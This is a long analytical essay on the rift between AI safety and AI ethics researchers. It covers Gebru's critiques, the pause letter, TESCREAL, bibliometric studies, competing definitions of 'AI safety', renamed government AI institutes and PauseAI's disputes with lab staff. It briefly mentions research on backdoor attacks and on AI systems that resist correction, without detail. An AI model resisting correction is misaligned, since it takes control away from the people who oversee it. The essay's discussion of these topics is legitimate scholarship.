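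The claim about the laboratories has some support, since Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI and people worried about AI risk founded Anthropic. It is much harder to show that the money came at the expense of AI ethics. Effective altruist donors were otherwise funding things like malaria nets, so they would not obviously have spent the money on studies of facial recognition instead. The argument works better for attention, since a legislator who spends an hour on extinction cannot spend that hour on software used in hiring. Gebru's list of donors is also very broad, ranging from Moskovitz, who paid for much of effective altruism, to Peter Thiel, whose connection she illustrates with a talk at a 2013 conference.

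Gebru's essay also contains boundary-work. She describes effective altruists as overwhelmingly white, male and backed by billionaires, and contrasts them with Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation that built language technology and licensed the data so that Māori would benefit first. She thereby presents her own side as accountable to the people affected. She also puts "AI safety" in quotation marks, much as scientists in Gieryn's account label their rivals "pseudo". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, use the term "boundary work" for disputes over who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics, but do not apply Gieryn's theory to these exchanges.

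Effective altruists also drew boundaries between themselves and their critics. Someone reposted the essay on the EA Forum and suggested a database of misinformation about effective altruism in major news outlets. A commenter advised against it, because the movement wanted to appeal to "smart people who respect the truth", who would see through attacks written in "the language of wokeism". The poster replied that people who start out talking that way often become careful and smart later. Neither answered Gebru's claims about money. Another commenter thought she was wrong that financial interests had captured effective altruism, but said the best way to disprove this was to work on the problems she had raised, such as the exploitation of data workers.

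Another Forum post, *how to engage with ai 4 social justice actors*, was friendlier. Its author thought the ethics researchers should be natural allies of effective altruists and deserved support against Google, and was puzzled that Gebru had tweeted about "longtermism and effective altruism bullshit". But the post also gave the researchers a new name, "AI4SJ" (AI for social justice), which, unlike "AI ethics", suggests a political cause rather than a field of research.

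### The pause letter and the parrots

On 28 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduces the letter, in which the signatories ask whether people should automate all jobs, develop minds that might replace humans and "risk loss of control of our civilization". They add that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions.

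The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", whose authors objected within days. Mitchell, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, said that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that suited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. Elon Musk was the best-known supporter, and his foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, making it the largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Some signatures on the letter were fake, including that of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

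The paper's four listed authors replied on 31 March in a joint statement published by DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, and pointed out that they had proposed them first. They also agreed that unelected tech leaders should not make the decisions about AI. But they thought fearmongering and hype overshadowed these proposals. They called longtermism a dangerous ideology, described the "powerful digital minds" in the letter as imaginary, and listed harms that were already happening: exploited workers and stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and power concentrated in a few hands. They wanted laws to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They also wanted migrants, content moderators, artists and gig workers to have a say, not just academics who depend on Silicon Valley money.

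The hostility is more interesting because both groups wanted to restrain the companies, and a coalition might have asked for both a pause and disclosure. Gieryn would expect people to stress their differences when a rival borrows their authority, since readers could have taken the citation to mean that Gebru and Bender feared a machine takeover. But Gebru and Bender also had an ordinary scholarly reason to object, whether or not they were defending professional territory. They had warned that language models lead people to imagine a mind behind the text, and the letter cited them in a discussion of human-competitive intelligence.

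DAIR's charge that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms was a little unfair. The letter did mention jobs and the power of technology companies, although it treated them mostly as questions about AI's future.

Two months later, more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that they included Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The signatories did not criticise AI ethics, and their statement was too short to cover much else about AI. But it put extinction on governments' agendas without mentioning present harms, and some signatories were building the technology they warned about. Both facts fit the argument Gebru had made in Wired.

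### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined "TESCREAL" as a name for the people they opposed. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are older movements whose members hope to transcend human limits through technology. Gebru and Torres published their article on this "bundle" in the journal *First Monday* in 2024.

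Torres explained in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that the acronym was needed because the same people were linked to several of the ideologies it names, and spelling out these connections for each person had become unmanageable. Bostrom, for instance, helped to found longtermism, was close to the rationalists, and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Gebru said she was mainly interested in eugenics. According to doabell's *Talk by Dr. Gebru*, she told an audience that the bundle belongs to a second wave of eugenics, which arose in the 1990s and sought to improve human beings through genetic engineering. One of her examples was a metric that effective altruists had used to score people, partly by IQ.

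The history of rationalism and effective altruism shows that these groups overlap, but it is less clear that their members share an outlook. Many LessWrong readers do not consider themselves part of the AI alignment community, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the belief that all safety researchers are strong longtermists among the oversimplified stories in this dispute. They also warn against attributing malign intent to the founders of AI safety, which is a risk when the eugenics argument is used against the whole field.

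A further objection is that an idea's origins do not determine whether it is true. If every founder of AI safety had been a eugenicist, people would still need to know whether a highly capable system could escape human control. Origins are more relevant when donors fund a particular vision of the future, because other people may reasonably want to know where that vision came from and whether it includes them.

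TESCREAL also illustrates Polletta and Jasper's point that outsiders may be the first to construct an identity. People called themselves rationalists or effective altruists long before Gebru and Torres wrote about them, but critics grouped the seven names together. Some safety researchers simplify the other side in return. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention those who dismiss ethics researchers as "AI capability deniers" or as people concerned with "non-technical" problems.

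### Counting co-authors

A few well-known people did most of the arguing in this quarrel. Roytburg and Miller examined whether ordinary researchers were also divided. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove papers that were not mainly about either subject, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

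Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of matching keywords. A score of 1 counted as pure safety, 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. About 45% of the papers were pure safety, 46% pure ethics and 9.5% mixed. They combined the scores of each author's papers in the same way, and studied the ties among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers.

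Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one camp, a measure called homophily. The figure was 73.5% for collaborations that included a safety researcher and 68.2% for those that included an ethics researcher. The overall figure is higher because a collaboration between the camps counts against both of them but only once in the total. For example, if 100 pairs of co-authors included 47 in which both worked on safety, 36 in which both worked on ethics, and 17 that crossed, 83% of all pairs would stay inside a camp. But only 47 of the 64 pairs with a safety researcher (73%) and 36 of the 53 with an ethics researcher (68%) would do so. If people in camps of these sizes chose co-authors at random, about half the pairs would stay inside one camp.

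Part of the gap between 83% and a half comes from how people are labelled. A joint paper counts towards the score of everyone who wrote it, so co-authors are more likely to share a label even if they have no preference for their own camp. Suppose two people have three papers each, one of them joint, and each person's camp is the subject of most of their papers. If the joint paper is about safety and each of the others is equally likely to be about safety or ethics, each person has a three-in-four chance of counting as a safety researcher. The chance that they share a label is then (3/4)² + (1/4)², or 62.5%, even though neither cares which camp the other is in.

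Roytburg and Miller describe the 83% as ties between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. But an author with only pure safety papers cannot have written one with somebody who has only pure ethics papers, because the joint paper would be on both their records. The 17% of ties between the two sides must therefore involve authors with mixed records, whom Roytburg and Miller seem to have assigned to a side. Such authors make up 51% of those with two or more papers, so the network is not simply two camps, although the keywords probably exaggerate the mixing, since the safety list includes words as common as "testing" and "validation".

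The sample covers the main ethics venues, with 814 papers from the conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and 535 from the one on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), together about a fifth of the total. Its omissions probably affect the coverage of safety more. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints and did not cover LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, so the safety people in the sample are the ones who submit papers to academic conferences. They may well be closer to ethics researchers than the rest of the safety community is.

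Roytburg and Miller compared their results with random labels and with randomly rewired networks. Those comparisons show that the pattern is not chance, but nobody would have expected two research specialties to mix at random. When nine papers in ten match only one list of keywords, their authors will mostly share a label whatever they think of the other side. To learn how much separation a difference in topic alone would produce, one would have to repeat the calculation for two subjects whose researchers have no quarrel, such as machine translation and speech recognition.

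Their other headline result is that 5% of papers carry over 85% of the ties between the fields, though the underlying figures are for authors, not papers. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers, and found that 88.1% of them ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. They concluded that contact between the fields depends on a few brokers and could easily break down. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the same measure was still 86.4%. Nearly all of the concentration therefore arises because some people have a great many co-authors, as in most of science.

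The evidence from distances between authors is similarly mixed. About 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, against 21.5% with shuffled labels, so there is some separation. The figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher is slightly less likely to be within five steps of another ethics researcher than of a safety researcher. On this evidence, AI ethics is a loose collection of groups, which does not fit well with the idea of a community uniting against outsiders.

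### Reading the papers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety. For ethics, they took everything FAccT and AIES had published since 2018 (1,775 papers). No peer-reviewed conference is devoted to AI safety alone, so for that field they added work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an earlier collection, for a total of 1,780 papers. They compared the vocabulary of the two sets, and one of them sorted each paper by the risks and remedies in its title and abstract.

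Terms related to racial disparity, facial recognition and the inability to challenge an automated decision appeared only in the ethics papers, while terms related to catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a model, appeared only in the safety papers. Both fields studied misuse, faulty benchmarks, weak governance and systems that nobody can explain, though often for different reasons. An ethics researcher may want a rejected applicant to get an explanation she can act on, while a safety researcher wants to see inside the model to monitor or control it. The most striking overlap was in methods for teaching AI systems human values.

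Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then had a language model score each paper from 1 to 4 on how far it engages with the other field's positions and how far it integrates the two fields' concerns. High and low scores give four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | An ethics paper argues that fears of losing control assume AI works better than it does |
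| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | A paper on making models robust to attack never mentions ethics research |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | One team handles fairness and another alignment, and nobody asks how the two interact |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | Researchers use a safety method for learning preferences to ask whose values a system should have |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify 95.4% of the papers as disengaged, but the label is misleading. They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, yet their scoring also counts papers that are about something else. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field. A mathematician working on adversarial attacks may have no opinion about Gebru, and a division of labour would explain her silence.

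Open confrontation is rare and comes mostly from ethics researchers, who wrote 26 of the 32 confrontational papers. Safety researchers wrote 38 of the 59 papers that bridge the fields. These counts alone don't show that ethics researchers are more hostile, because they also have more reason to object if they believe the other field is taking their money and attention. Safety researchers can often ignore ethics researchers with little consequence, and the counts don't treat this as confrontation.

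These classifications are uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was modest (0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures are not fully independent of the model.

Another language model recorded what the 163 engaged or integrated papers said about particular risks and remedies. The authors endorsed the risk or remedy in 71% of cases, accepted it with conditions in 26%, and contested it in about 1%. No human checked this coding independently, and authors mostly write about risks they believe in. Still, the result suggests that people who discuss both fields seldom deny that the other side's problems exist. They argue more about how to frame catastrophic risk and how much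 priority it deserves.

### Asking the researchers

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about "human research", by which they mean collecting data directly from people through experiments, interviews or fieldwork. Respondents in every discipline valued such research more than they practised it. Technical researchers preferred it less strongly and collaborated less across disciplines than sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with the people and institutions around it.

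Some of the reasons were practical. One interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000, while another had lost the grant for a planned $300,000 study of people working with AI. Other reasons were about standing. A theoretical researcher avoided human studies because "people will think I am just here because I'm a woman", so her choice of method also affected which group would accept her.

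The survey also asked about four risks, including human extinction and the loss of human skills. Respondents from different disciplines largely agreed on how serious each was, which counts against the idea that technical people dismiss present harms and everyone else dismisses extinction. But Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which exists to bring the two fields together. People who think the other field is a distraction were less likely to attend. The study also sorted people by discipline, so its technical group may include researchers who work on fairness.

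### What keeps them apart

Most AI safety and AI ethics researchers work apart because they study different problems with different methods. The two fields also began separately, before there was much to fight over. The co-authorship data and the thousands of papers that never mention the other field fit this explanation, and boundary-work adds little to it.

The public quarrel involves fewer people, and differences in method explain little of it. Gebru and Mitchell are computer scientists, as were many who signed the pause letter. The two sides disagreed about which harms should come first and who should decide, and the dispute was bitter partly because the safety side had far richer donors. An interviewee told Bo and colleagues that even at IASEAI "the safety groups have money and presence". Moral priorities and funding are hard to separate, because donors who put preventing extinction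 first will fund people who agree. None of these studies measured the effect of funding. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding out of their study but acknowledged that it may be the main cause of confrontation.

Identity seems to have worsened the quarrel but not started it. Names such as "AI4SJ" and "TESCREAL" let people reject a whole group, including members who agree with them. A researcher who wants both a fairness audit and a test for deception then has to explain which side she is on.

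Most proposals for bringing the fields together address the first separation. Roytburg and Miller want shared benchmarks, such as one that requires a model to resist misuse while treating different groups fairly. They also suggest joint conference tracks and an exchange of methods, in which ethics researchers would audit models using safety researchers' tools for looking inside them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose that the fields work together on shared problems, such as what evaluations can prove and how safeguards interfere with one another. Interference between safeguards is a good reason to cooperate. Researchers have found that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups, so a safety team that leaves fairness to others may cause the harm they are trying to prevent.

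Such projects could improve research where the fields overlap, but they would not change who pays for it or which harms take priority. Contact alone may not change much either. One of Bo's interviewees found the IASEAI conference's attempts to bridge the fields superficial and said they "didn't quite work this year". Bo and colleagues address funding more directly by asking funders to allow for the higher cost of studying people. They also warn against "human-washing", in which researchers add a few participants to a study to make it look better grounded than it is.

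DAIR's demand that the people affected have a say is harder to meet. Roytburg and Miller suggest that safety researchers borrow participatory design, in which those people help shape a system, to find out which human values an AI should follow. That would let content moderators and gig workers state their views, but a laboratory could still build the system over their objections.

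## The dispute over what counts as AI safety research

Roytburg and Miller had to choose their own keywords to identify AI safety papers because the field has no agreed definition. The lack of a definition also matters to funders, conference organisers and governments, which use the phrase "AI safety" when deciding whom to fund, publish and consult.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a very broad definition, which they call the Safety Conception. On this definition, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes both a study of racial bias in lending software and a study of whether a model would resist being switched off.

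The definition still leaves a good deal out. Whether a company has any right to make decisions about other people's lives is a question of legitimacy, not only of harm. A rejected loan applicant may deserve an explanation even if giving one prevents no future mistake. The definition also mostly excludes research on justice for people whom AI has already harmed and on using AI to improve democracy.

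### Two habits that narrow the field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked but often work with a narrower one. Many describe the field as mainly concerned with catastrophes from future systems. Wikipedia's article defined AI safety as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then added that the field was particularly concerned with existential risk. Some researchers write "AGI safety" for what their colleagues call "AI safety", which Harding and Kirk-Giannini take as a sign that these researchers have catastrophe in mind.

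Other researchers treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, in which people identify hazards, estimate how likely they are and recommend ways to reduce them. Testing whether an image classifier still works on blurred photographs fits this description well, but Bostrom's argument that intelligent agents will tend to seek power does not, nor does a proposal to license large models. A strict engineering definition would exclude much of the field's founding work.

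The wide definition has the advantage of explaining what existing research has in common. Most technical work on AI safety consists of experiments on current models, and its methods often apply to small harms as well as large ones. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of its training text, so it would be odd to assign these problems to different fields.

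The philosophers also argue that the wide definition would reduce more harm, because people would judge projects on their merits. Two teams could run the same experiments on a current model, but only one might present its results as a step towards controlling future systems. A definition limited to future catastrophes would count only that team's work as AI safety research, even though presenting the results that way doesn't make the experiments any better.

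Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this gatekeeping, and it comes close to what Gieryn calls monopolisation. People who already accept the argument about future systems keep the funding and the authority, while others doing the same work count as outsiders. But a researcher can sometimes gain acceptance by adding a paragraph to her introduction, so this exclusion is much milder than Combe's.

They want work on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences, and they want AI companies to merge their "ethics" and "safety" teams. Funders would also consider projects that never mention catastrophe. This would be expansion in Gieryn's sense, because people who study social harms would gain access to money and policy meetings that the safety community now dominates. But the safety community could also expand by claiming authority over bias and privacy. Some people in responsible AI,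 a field that overlaps with AI ethics, already claim credit for safety. According to a blog post from the Edinburgh Futures Institute, interdisciplinary responsible AI teams developed almost all of the most effective AI safety tools.

### What a wide definition might lose

People who entered the field because they feared extinction have an obvious reason to object to counting all harms as AI safety. The catastrophic meaning is as old as the phrase "AI safety", as the two philosophers admit. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI Safety Policy Won't Go On Like This* said the central question was "how do we prevent AI from killing us?" and treated even preventing permanent totalitarianism as secondary. If all harms count, a foundation could double its spending on AI safety without funding anyone who works on that question.

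Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that research on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented more harm than other research, but they suspect that it would not.

Their reply assumes that people can compare the merits of very different projects. Researchers can measure whether a lending model treats two groups differently, but they have no way to measure how much a paper has reduced the chance of extinction. The philosophers point out that technical work is easier to assess when the systems exist. Reviewers in an open competition might therefore favour work on present harms because those harms are easier to measure, even when they are no worse. A separate budget for catastrophic risk protects against this.

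The practical argument is also partly true by construction. It compares an imaginary community that ranks projects only by how much harm they prevent with communities that do the same under an added restriction, so the unrestricted community must do at least as well. In a real community with a broad remit, fashions and friendships would still influence which projects people chose. The point about what safety research has in common is more convincing, but people can accept it and still want separate budgets.

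### Cooperating without a definition

People can also share the name "AI safety" without agreeing on what it means. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the term "boundary object" for something that different groups can share but understand differently. Despite the similar name, a boundary object is nearly the opposite of boundary-work, because it helps groups cooperate rather than separating them.

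Wang (2024) argues in *Contesting AI Safety* that AI safety is a boundary object, a concept that different groups can share while understanding it differently. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered civil rights, job disruption, biological threats and foreign actors training models, all in the name of safe and trustworthy AI. A civil rights lawyer and a biologist worried about engineered viruses could both support it without agreeing on whose work counted as safety.

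The disagreement is harder to avoid when someone has to decide whether a particular system is safe. Wang compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. The Blueprint's principle of "Safe and Effective Systems" concerns harm, including discrimination, that a system causes in normal operation, and it calls for independent audits and limits on the use of data. SB 1047 mainly aimed to stop certain AI models from causing mass casualties or enormous financial damage.

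A small model that an employer uses to rank job applicants, and that consistently marks women down, would fail the Blueprint's standard but pass SB 1047's, because it has no realistic way to cause a mass-casualty event. A powerful general-purpose model that uses data properly and treats different groups alike could meet the Blueprint's standard in ordinary use and still fail SB 1047's if a determined criminal could get it to help attack a power grid. Neither standard became binding, since the Blueprint was only advisory and California's governor vetoed SB 1047.

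Wang wants people to ask whose safety is at issue. At the British AI Safety Summit in 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" Harris applied "existential", the safety community's word for the gravest risks, to a harm that the community usually treats as outside its field.

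A vague term also lets powerful people add their own aims. Wang thinks American controls on chip exports are mostly about competition with China, but officials can also present them as safety measures because the controls limit who can build advanced systems.

### Counting the wider field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, tried to find out what AI safety researchers study. They searched two academic databases for papers that combined terms for AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". This produced 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential ones. They excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, showed no clear concern with making it safe, or applied only to one narrow use. That left 383 papers, all found by 1 November 2023.

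They sorted the papers by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples that make a classifier unreliable. Other groups covered inadequate monitoring, badly specified systems, weak control, unsafe exploration by systems that learn through trial and error, deliberate attacks, and conditions that change after training. The smallest of the eight groups, "undesirable behavior", included papers on AI systems that resist correction and the few that directly discussed existential risk.

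Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues a long tradition of making technology safe, as engineers have done with aircraft and nuclear power. They warn that equating the field with existential risk may exclude researchers with other reasons for caring about safety, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the predictions of catastrophe against safety measures in general. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Tech Policy Press), Kasirzadeh adds that practical lawmakers may be wary of what sounds like science fiction. Neither author wants researchers to stop studying existential risk.

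The breadth the reviewers found depends heavily on their search. If robustness to noise counts as AI safety, then many researchers who study noise count as AI safety researchers, including statisticians working on mislabelled photographs who may not consider themselves part of the field. The reviewers acknowledge that they left out LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and most preprints, where people worried about extinction often publish. When they later compared AI safety with AI ethics and included work from safety laboratories, catastrophic risk stood out as a safety topic. The review is good evidence that many people do safety work without discussing extinction, but poor evidence of their share of the field.

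Their proposal would also expand the field, mostly to the benefit of engineers and machine-learning researchers who study reliability. These researchers could apply for money that donors set aside because of fears about advanced AI. People who worry about extinction would gain respectability from the association with aviation safety, much as some activists stress their similarity to the mainstream. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that a broader field could attract more funding overall, but they don't test this. If total funding stayed the same, any money for the newcomers would leave less for people already in the field.

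### Narrower names

"AI alignment" is a narrower name than "AI safety". A perfectly obedient model could still help a terrorist, so if funders defined the field as alignment, they would favour alignment specialists over people who work on misuse. That definition could serve monopolisation, but people have also broadened the meaning of "alignment". Wang, for example, asks whether discrimination by existing systems is itself a sign that AI is misaligned.

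"AI notkilleveryoneism" is much harder to apply to other problems. The LessWrong commenter remembered people trying to rebrand the field this way for a while, and thought the name did "a nice job centering the core issue". It would direct attention and money to people working to prevent extinction if universities and ministries used it, but persuading them might be difficult. Gieryn's theory does not explain the name's appeal very well, because scientists seeking authority would probably choose a more dignified one. Taylor and Whittier's account fits better, since people who use the name can easily recognise others with the same priorities.

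### From safety to security in Britain

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

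Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But eWeek contrasted the announcement with the institute's original 2023 aim to "explore all the risks", including social harms. Both accounts could be accurate if the staff had never spent much time on bias, but the government had still narrowed what it promised to do.

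Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave a fuller explanation in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body, and that other programmes in his department dealt with bias. He also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The institute's remit therefore still included the danger that most worries the AI safety community, even though its name no longer included "safety".

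Sending work on bias to other programmes looks more like a division of labour than an attempt to discredit it. Mentioning freedom of speech may also have been meant to avoid accusations of censorship, which would fit Gieryn's protection of autonomy, although Kyle did not give this as a reason. Scientists at the institute gained closer ties to the Home Office and the security services, which gained more say in what counts as a serious risk. People who study social harms lost a claim on the government's best-known AI body. AI Now (2025), a research institute critical of the AI industry, saw the change as a turn towards using advanced AI in defence and warned that such systems could themselves threaten national security.

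### From safety to innovation in America

In June 2025, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. He also said the centre would keep commercial AI secure by national security standards. Carvao (2025) called this language "somewhat contradictory".

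The centre's duties changed less than its name. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that its main role looked "more or less the same", because its staff would still test models, write guidance and make voluntary agreements with companies. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the continuation of its core mission. But Lutnick also told the centre to guard against foreign regulation of American technology. His reasons fit Gieryn's protection of autonomy, except that Lutnick, a government official, was defending the freedom of companies, while Gieryn's scientists defended their own.

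The centre gained little authority. In April 2026, the White House removed the centre's new head after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June, officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that some in the administration saw this as an attempt by the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and his allies to gain more control over testing. OpenAI and other companies wanted the centre to keep its powers.

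The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre's name is unlikely to explain the gap. Still, security officials gained influence over AI testing in both countries. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security issue overshadows the risks to privacy, civil rights and consumers.

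CAISI, which had already dropped "safety" from its name, has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The change followed a September 2026 order in which President Trump told the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because he thought the new term better captured the technology's promise. Researchers already use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people, but the government now uses the term for existing AI as well. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the order kept the existing legal definition of AI for the time being.

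Earlier in 2026, the government had also removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations. An official explained that the agency wanted to encourage innovation. Yet FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists task groups on bias in generative tools and on chemical and biological security, a combination that Harding and Kirk-Giannini would call AI safety.

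## Laboratory staff, pause campaigners and the disowning of violence

Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety research by the harm a project aims to prevent, regardless of who funds it. Many people in the community care a great deal about the funding, because the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, also employ many of the researchers who study its dangers. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a prominent researcher who had worked at Coefficient Giving, announced he was joining Anthropic. Holly Elmore commented "Sellout," according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*, an interview posted on LessWrong.

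Elmore runs PauseAI US, the American branch of a group that campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development. She came to this work through the principles of effective altruism, but keeps PauseAI open to people who don't share them. Her accusation that Carlsmith sold out makes sense only if he once belonged to the cause. Gamson's phrase "thems inside" fits the people she attacks, because outsiders would assume most of them were her allies.

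### Whether someone who builds frontier AI can belong

The campaigners base their criticism on what many laboratory staff say they believe. The EA Forum post *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye* criticises people who give AI a double-digit chance of killing everyone "but are still friendly with the labs", and those who take a salary from the labs anyway. The campaigners argue that such people are gambling with the lives of others who never agreed to it. They say these people also give the companies their skills and a reputation for caution, which helps the companies recruit more people like them. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, once said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

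Some campaigners also blame the institutions that send people to the companies. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt complained that 80,000 Hours advertised jobs at AI companies, including IT support and senior software engineering, as "handpicked" for tackling the world's most pressing problems. 80,000 Hours removed one of the jobs he had flagged and kept most of the rest.

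Laboratory staff have a serious argument for working there. *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, reproduces an account of their reasoning by Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic. He wrote that his colleagues there understood the risks well but expected nobody else to act responsibly, so they thought they had to build the technology themselves. If someone is going to build it anyway, it helps to have people present who would recognise a warning sign and object, and a boycott by everyone who is worried would remove those people. Safety researchers also need access to the newest models, and their methods protect nobody unless the people training those models use them.

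One engineer's refusal to work at an AI company probably changes little, because the company hires another. But public shaming, which Elmore discussed with the podcast host Liron Shapira, could discourage the replacements too. If enough people thought these jobs disgraceful, the companies would struggle to hire anyone good. Such a shift in opinion is hard to imagine while so many respected members of the community hold these jobs, which may be why Elmore attacks respected members.

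Her targets include people who don't work at AI companies. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Shapira lists effective altruists, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, himself and even Yudkowsky, who expects a sufficiently powerful AI to kill everyone. Shapira objected to her psychoanalysing them. A rule against working at a laboratory is easy to apply, but extending it to people who tolerate laboratory staff would exclude much of the community.

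Drawing this boundary seems to have been painful for Elmore. In June 2025 she described herself as "like a spurned lover who can't believe the love wasn't real", because effective altruists had failed to support a pause (Elmore 2025, *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*). In another comment, she called the movement's AI safety wing a "weird elitist conspiracy to have stake in the Singularity". This fits Taylor and Whittier's account better than Gieryn's, in which scientists wanted authority and showed little sign of personal hurt. But Elmore also has a practical interest in the quarrel, since PauseAI competes with the laboratories for the same worried people.

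Not all of Elmore's opponents support the companies. A member called Denkenberger replied that most effective altruists and rationalists would probably oppose a pause now because they think it would increase the overall risk, but would also dislike the companies' racing and their opposition to regulation. He cited the researcher Carl Shulman. Elmore said Shulman had told her that he objected to unilateral pauses, which PauseAI doesn't advocate. If so, she and Shulman disagreed less about policy than about whom to be friends with in the meantime.

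### How 2026 moved the line

On 21 March 2026 protesters marched from Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco to the offices of OpenAI and xAI. The organisers, Stop The AI Race (2026), wanted the head of every major laboratory to commit publicly to pausing if all the other laboratories did the same. They noted that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in January that he was open to the idea.

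*SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported "dozens" of protesters, while Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) reported nearly 200. The event page later listed 189 attendees. The protesters included academics, former laboratory employees and members of PauseAI and another campaign, QuitGPT. Elmore and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, both spoke. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the crowd as mostly men and nearly all white. Futurism reports that Michaël Trazzi, one of the organisers, called the protest the biggest AI safety protest in American history.

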